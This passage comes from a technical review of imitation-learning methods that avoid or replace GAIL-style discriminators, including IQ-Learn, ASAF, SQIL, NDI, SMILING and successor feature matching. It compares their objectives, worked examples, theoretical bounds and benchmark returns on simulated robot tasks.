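This guarantee weakens in practice. The objective need not be concave in a neural network's weights. The experiments mostly use the χ² divergence, another f-divergence, for which φ(r) = r − r²/(4α). This function increases only up to r = 2α, and training can leave that region even though the optimum lies within it. With continuous actions, V is too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy and goes back to alternating between policy and Q updates. Garg and colleagues argue that their policy step always moves towards exp(Q), whereas ValueDICE's can move away from it.

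IQ-Learn's objective also includes an entropy bonus, which moves the learned policy away from the expert's. In the two-action example with one-step episodes and α = 0.5, IQ-Learn learns a 68/32 split between the actions instead of the expert's 80/20. Reducing the bonus's weight to 0.01, the value used in the robot experiments, brings the split to 79.8/20.2.

*Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Ren and colleagues showing that IQ-Learn can perform poorly when the dynamics are random. The 2024 paper adds that IQ-Learn can struggle when the value function is more complex than the reward, as in a maze with a simple goal. Sampling bias is a likely cause of the weakness under random dynamics. If the learner uses the single next state in each recorded step, the χ² loss gains an extra term, γ²/(4α) times the variance of V(s′). The learner can reduce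 that term by giving all possible next states the same value, even when some are much better than others.

### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

Barde, Roy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020), keep the classifier and remove reinforcement learning. Their method, ASAF, builds the discriminator from two policies, the current π_old and a trainable π_new. For a trajectory τ, let q(τ) be the product of a policy's action probabilities along it. Then

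D(τ) = q_new(τ) / (q_new(τ) + q_old(τ))

The environment's transition probabilities cancel because they would multiply every term. Training D with the usual cross-entropy loss adjusts π_new, which then becomes the next π_old.

With unlimited data, the best discriminator has π_new equal to the expert's policy, so one round is enough. In the two-action example, starting from a 50/50 policy, the correct density ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which only an 80/20 policy produces. The KL-penalised policy update gives the same answer and is just as sensitive to errors in the logit.

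The density chasm remains a problem, and it is much wider for whole trajectories than for single steps. If expert and policy differ by 0.1 nats per step, their 1,000-step trajectories differ by 100 nats. Barde and colleagues therefore also cut trajectories into short windows. Using one-step windows amounts to assuming that the expert visits each state as often as the policy does. Suppose that in some state the expert splits its choices between two actions 80/20, while the policy splits them 50/50. If the expert visits that state four times as often as the policy, the best update moves the policy to about 74/26 instead of 80/20. The expert's policy is still a fixed point of the update, so this error need not change the final result.

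Barde and colleagues report that their methods performed as well as or better than common imitation methods on various discrete and continuous tasks. A variant that does not assume equal visits is theoretically sounder but did worse than the one-step version in more complex environments.

### Estimating the expert's density once

SQIL, a method from Reddy and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 to every expert pair and 0 to every pair from the learner. It samples equal numbers of each, so a pair's average reward is ρE/(ρE + ρπ), exactly the output of an optimal discriminator. This average changes with the policy, even though the two reward values are fixed. As the learner improves, it collects more expert-like pairs, which receive a reward of 0. Barde and colleagues warn that this can destabilise training so severely that it needs early stopping.

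Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, do fix the expert part of the reward. Their method, neural density imitation (NDI), fits a density model to the demonstrations and then leaves it unchanged. It relies on the identity

−KL(ρπ‖ρE) = (average of log ρE under ρπ) + (entropy of ρπ)

The first term is the return for a fixed reward, log ρE. Maximizing this term alone would make the policy always go left in the two-action example, because the expert goes left more often. The entropy term counteracts this by spreading out the policy's visits.

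Computing the entropy would require the unknown density ρπ, so Kim and colleagues replace the entropy with a lower bound that holds under an assumption about the environment. The bound is the sum of the entropy of the starting state, (1 + γ) times the policy's entropy, and a measure of how much information each state provides about the next. This makes the objective a lower bound on the negative reverse KL divergence, so raising the objective lowers an upper bound on the divergence. Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the objective because each term that depends on the policy becomes a reward.

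The bound assumes that the next state is at least as unpredictable as the action, and the extra γ stands in for the next state's unpredictability. In the two-action example the state never changes, so the bound fails. Maximising it at γ = 0.99 gives a 67/33 split even with a perfect density model. The practical algorithm sets the weights of the entropy terms separately.

NDI's main weakness is that nothing corrects the density model once it is trained. On Ant, one type of density model had false peaks, and the policy converged on them, reaching a return of 555 compared with the expert's 4,362. A discriminator that kept training could have learned to classify those states as the policy's. With an energy-based model, which learns the density only up to a constant factor, the policy avoided this problem and reached 4,293.

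The table shows returns as a percentage of the expert's, with one demonstration per task. The NDI column uses the energy-based model.

| Task | GAIL (Garg and colleagues) | ValueDICE (Garg and colleagues) | IQ-Learn | GAIL (Kim and colleagues) | ValueDICE (Kim and colleagues) | NDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 92 | 94 | 100 | 91 | 77 | 97 |
| HalfCheetah | 60 | 75 | 100 | 73 | 83 | 109 |
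| Walker2d | 76 | 73 | 97 | 79 | 67 | 101 |
| Ant | 49 | 38 | 93 | 53 | 23 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 4 | 12 | 98 | 4 | 7 | 98 |

IQ-Learn and NDI come close to the expert on every task. ValueDICE beats GAIL on three tasks in one study and two in the other. In its original evaluation, ValueDICE matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every task except Walker2d. The two studies in the table are not fully independent, since they share two authors and have the same GAIL return on Ant.

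### SMILING: regression in place of classification

Wu and colleagues replace the classifier with two diffusion models and need only the expert's states, not its actions. Their method, SMILING, blurs each state s with noise:

s_t = e^(−t) · s + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · (standard normal noise)

The score at noise level t is the gradient of the log density of the blurred states, and it points towards more likely states. The diffusion score divergence is the average squared difference between the learner's score and the expert's, taken over the learner's states, random noise, and values of t between 0 and T.

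Ordinary regression can learn each score. When the original state is known, the score of its blurred version has a simple formula:

c = (e^(−t) · s − s_t) / (1 − e^(−2t))

The target c is the added noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed. A network that predicts c from s_t and t learns the average of c for each s_t and t, which equals the score of the whole distribution. SMILING fits the expert's network g_E once, before training the policy, and refits the learner's network g_π in every round.

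The obvious estimate of the divergence, the average of ‖g_E − g_π‖², can be badly wrong. If the two true scores differ by 10 at some point and g_π is off by 0.1, the estimate there is about 98 or 102 instead of 100. The error is roughly 2 × 10 × 0.1, so it grows without limit as the two scores move apart.

Using c in place of the learner's score does not work either. Its average is correct, but squaring the difference adds the variance of c. That variance depends on the policy, so a learner could lower the estimate without getting closer to the expert. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of it, which gives each state the cost

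cost(s) = average of ( ‖g_E − c‖² − ‖g_π − c‖² )

In the same example, the error falls to 0.1² = 0.01, however far apart the scores are. The cost is the noise-prediction error of the expert's network minus that of the learner's network. DRAIL, the diffusion-based discriminator, computes its logit from the same kind of difference but trains with a classification loss.

### How SMILING relates to the density ratio

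For this noise process, by a standard identity, T times Wu and colleagues' score divergence equals KL(ρπ‖ρE) between the state distributions, minus the KL divergence that remains at noise level T. The remainder shrinks exponentially with T. Wu and colleagues present their divergence as not an f-divergence, but it is therefore close to a scaled KL divergence, which is one. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 2 apart, the KL divergence is 2 nats, and T times the score divergence is 2(1 − e^(−2T)). With perfect networks, −T · cost(s) is almost exactly the log density ratio of the states, which is AIRL's reward.

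SMILING differs in estimating the ratio by score regression, which can learn each distribution's mean from that distribution's samples alone. For the two bell curves 20 nats apart, with 1,000 samples from each, this cuts the standard error of the log ratio's slope from about 2.2 with logistic regression to about 0.045. The advantage depends on correct extrapolation, because computing the cost requires the expert's score at the learner's states, where there may be no demonstrations. A straight-line fit extrapolates correctly in this example, but a neural network may not.

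SMILING still alternates between fitting a reward and training a policy:

1. Fit g_π to states from all earlier policies.
2. Compute the cost from g_E and g_π.
3. Train a policy to minimise that cost, and return to the start.

Wu and colleagues write this as a two-player zero-sum game. In the theory, each policy step holds the cost fixed and fully optimises against it, the same procedure that made the two-action policy swing between extremes. The guarantee covers a random mixture of all the policies, so it can hold even if the individual policies oscillate forever.

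### What the regret bounds establish

With true costs between 0 and 1 per step, the gap between the mixture's expected total cost and the expert's is, ignoring logarithms, at most of order

√(V · H · ε) + H · ε

V is the smaller of the two expected total costs. The error ε is the sum of the squared error of the expert's score, the reinforcement-learning error, the average regret in fitting g_π, and a term for experts that the policy class cannot represent. Since V is at most the horizon H, the gap grows at most linearly with H. The proof assumes that, for every policy, the scores are smooth and the network class can represent them.

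The bound is most useful when the expert's cost is close to zero, because the gap then shrinks in proportion to ε instead of √ε. Suppose the only error comes from having a finite sample of N = 10,000 independent expert states, and the class of score networks has a log size of 10. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 per cent of the largest possible cost, compared with 3.2 per cent for a typical bound based on an integral probability metric. Both figures would be higher with 10,000 correlated steps from real demonstrations.

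Wu and colleagues also state a tighter bound, √(Var · ε) + H · ε, where Var is the smaller of the expert's and learner's variances in total cost. In the proof, they confuse this with the variance of the cost at a random step. Suppose an expert alternates for 1,000 steps between a state that costs 0 and one that costs 1, while a learner on a fixed schedule spends 51 per cent of its steps in the costly state. Neither total varies, so the inequality in the proof limits the gap in total cost to 1, but the actual gap is 10. The bound with V does not depend on this part of the proof.

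### Humanoid results

Wu and colleagues tested SMILING on six simulated tasks, four of them with humanoids, using five state-only demonstrations per task and five seeds. All episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a reward for survival could not explain the results. On five tasks, SMILING clearly outperformed the other methods, which included IQ-Learn, DiffAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic. On the crawling task, it got through a tunnel much as the expert did, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic collapsed. It also walked through a field of poles, though less steadily than the expert. No method matched the expert at sitting down, but SMILING learned fastest.

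On the running task, Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned faster at first, but its performance oscillated strongly after 2 million steps, and SMILING overtook it by 3 million. On humanoid walking, SMILING approached the expert's level with 5,000 expert states, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed 25,000. Both methods used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of their rewards. SMILING's reward takes more computation because each value is an average over 500 noise samples.

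### Matching average features

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, replace the discriminator with a formula. A network computes a vector of features φ(s) for each state, and the successor features ψ are the expected discounted sum of these vectors over an episode. Among all rewards of the form w · φ(s) with w no longer than a fixed length, the one that best separates expert from policy has w in the direction of ψE − ψπ. The method, SFM, therefore uses

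r(s) = φ(s) · (ψE − ψπ)

This reward contains no density ratio. With one feature per action in the two-action example, a 50/50 policy gets 0.3 for left and −0.3 for right, and a 95/5 policy gets −0.15 and 0.15. For fixed features, a small policy step on this reward is a gradient step that reduces ½‖ψE − ψπ‖², so both parts of the loop share one objective. A policy that fully maximised each frozen reward would still jump between always left and always right.

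SFM also shortens the critic's delay. The value of an action is ψ(s,a) · w, so it changes as soon as w does. Some delay remains because SFM must still update ψ as the policy and the learned features change during training.

The method can match only what its features measure. If the only feature is sideways position, driving straight into an obstacle matches an expert who passes it equally often on either side. Jain and colleagues tried six kinds of features and got the best results from features that help predict the next state. They also note that SFM does not solve the exploration problem.

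Across ten control tasks, with one state-only demonstration per task and ten seeds, SFM's average normalised return was 16 per cent higher than its competitors'. SFM significantly outperformed IQ-Learn even though IQ-Learn also had the expert's actions, so IQ-Learn's near-expert results were not repeated on this benchmark. SFM did almost as well with TD3 as with TD7, a stronger successor. The adversarial methods did worse overall with TD3 than with TD7, mainly on four-legged robots, even though they used a decaying learning rate, a special optimiser and a gradient penalty, which SFM did not use, to stabilise training.

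### The case for keeping the discriminator

Adversarial methods are still competitive with some of these alternatives. GAIL and Discriminator-Actor-Critic often match ValueDICE, and in tests by Jain and colleagues the adversarial methods did about equally well with TD3 and TD7 on the running and two-legged walking tasks. Most of the comparisons also predate recent improvements and do not include C-GAIL's damping, OPT-AIL's optimistic exploration or PIRO's limit on changes to the reward.

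A discriminator also adapts easily to demonstrations without actions, since it only needs different inputs. IQ-Learn needs a modified objective, and its return on Hopper with one demonstration was 2,507 from states alone and 3,546 with actions. Discriminators don't have this advantage over SMILING or SFM, which both learn from states.

An explicit reward is easier to cap, correct for episodes that end early, or combine with a task reward. IQ-Learn can recover a reward afterwards, and on Hopper the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, compared with 0.90 for GAIL. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, so it does not transfer easily to another environment. GAIL's reward has a similar limit, because it becomes constant once the policy matches the expert.

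| Method | What it removes | What remains difficult | Expert actions needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueDICE | separate reward and critic; need for on-policy data | two-player training; bias under random dynamics | yes | mixed against GAIL |
| IQ-Learn | separate reward; for discrete actions, also the separate policy | random dynamics; alternation with continuous actions | in the standard version | near expert on five robots; weaker in later studies |
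| ASAF | reinforcement learning | ratios between whole trajectories | yes | on par with or better than common methods |
| NDI | discriminator | density errors that nothing corrects | yes | near expert on five robots with one type of density model |
| SMILING | classification | alternation; scores far from the demonstrations | no | best on five of six tasks |
| SFM | discriminator training; need to relearn values when the reward changes | choice of features; exploration | no | 16 per cent above competitors on ten tasks |
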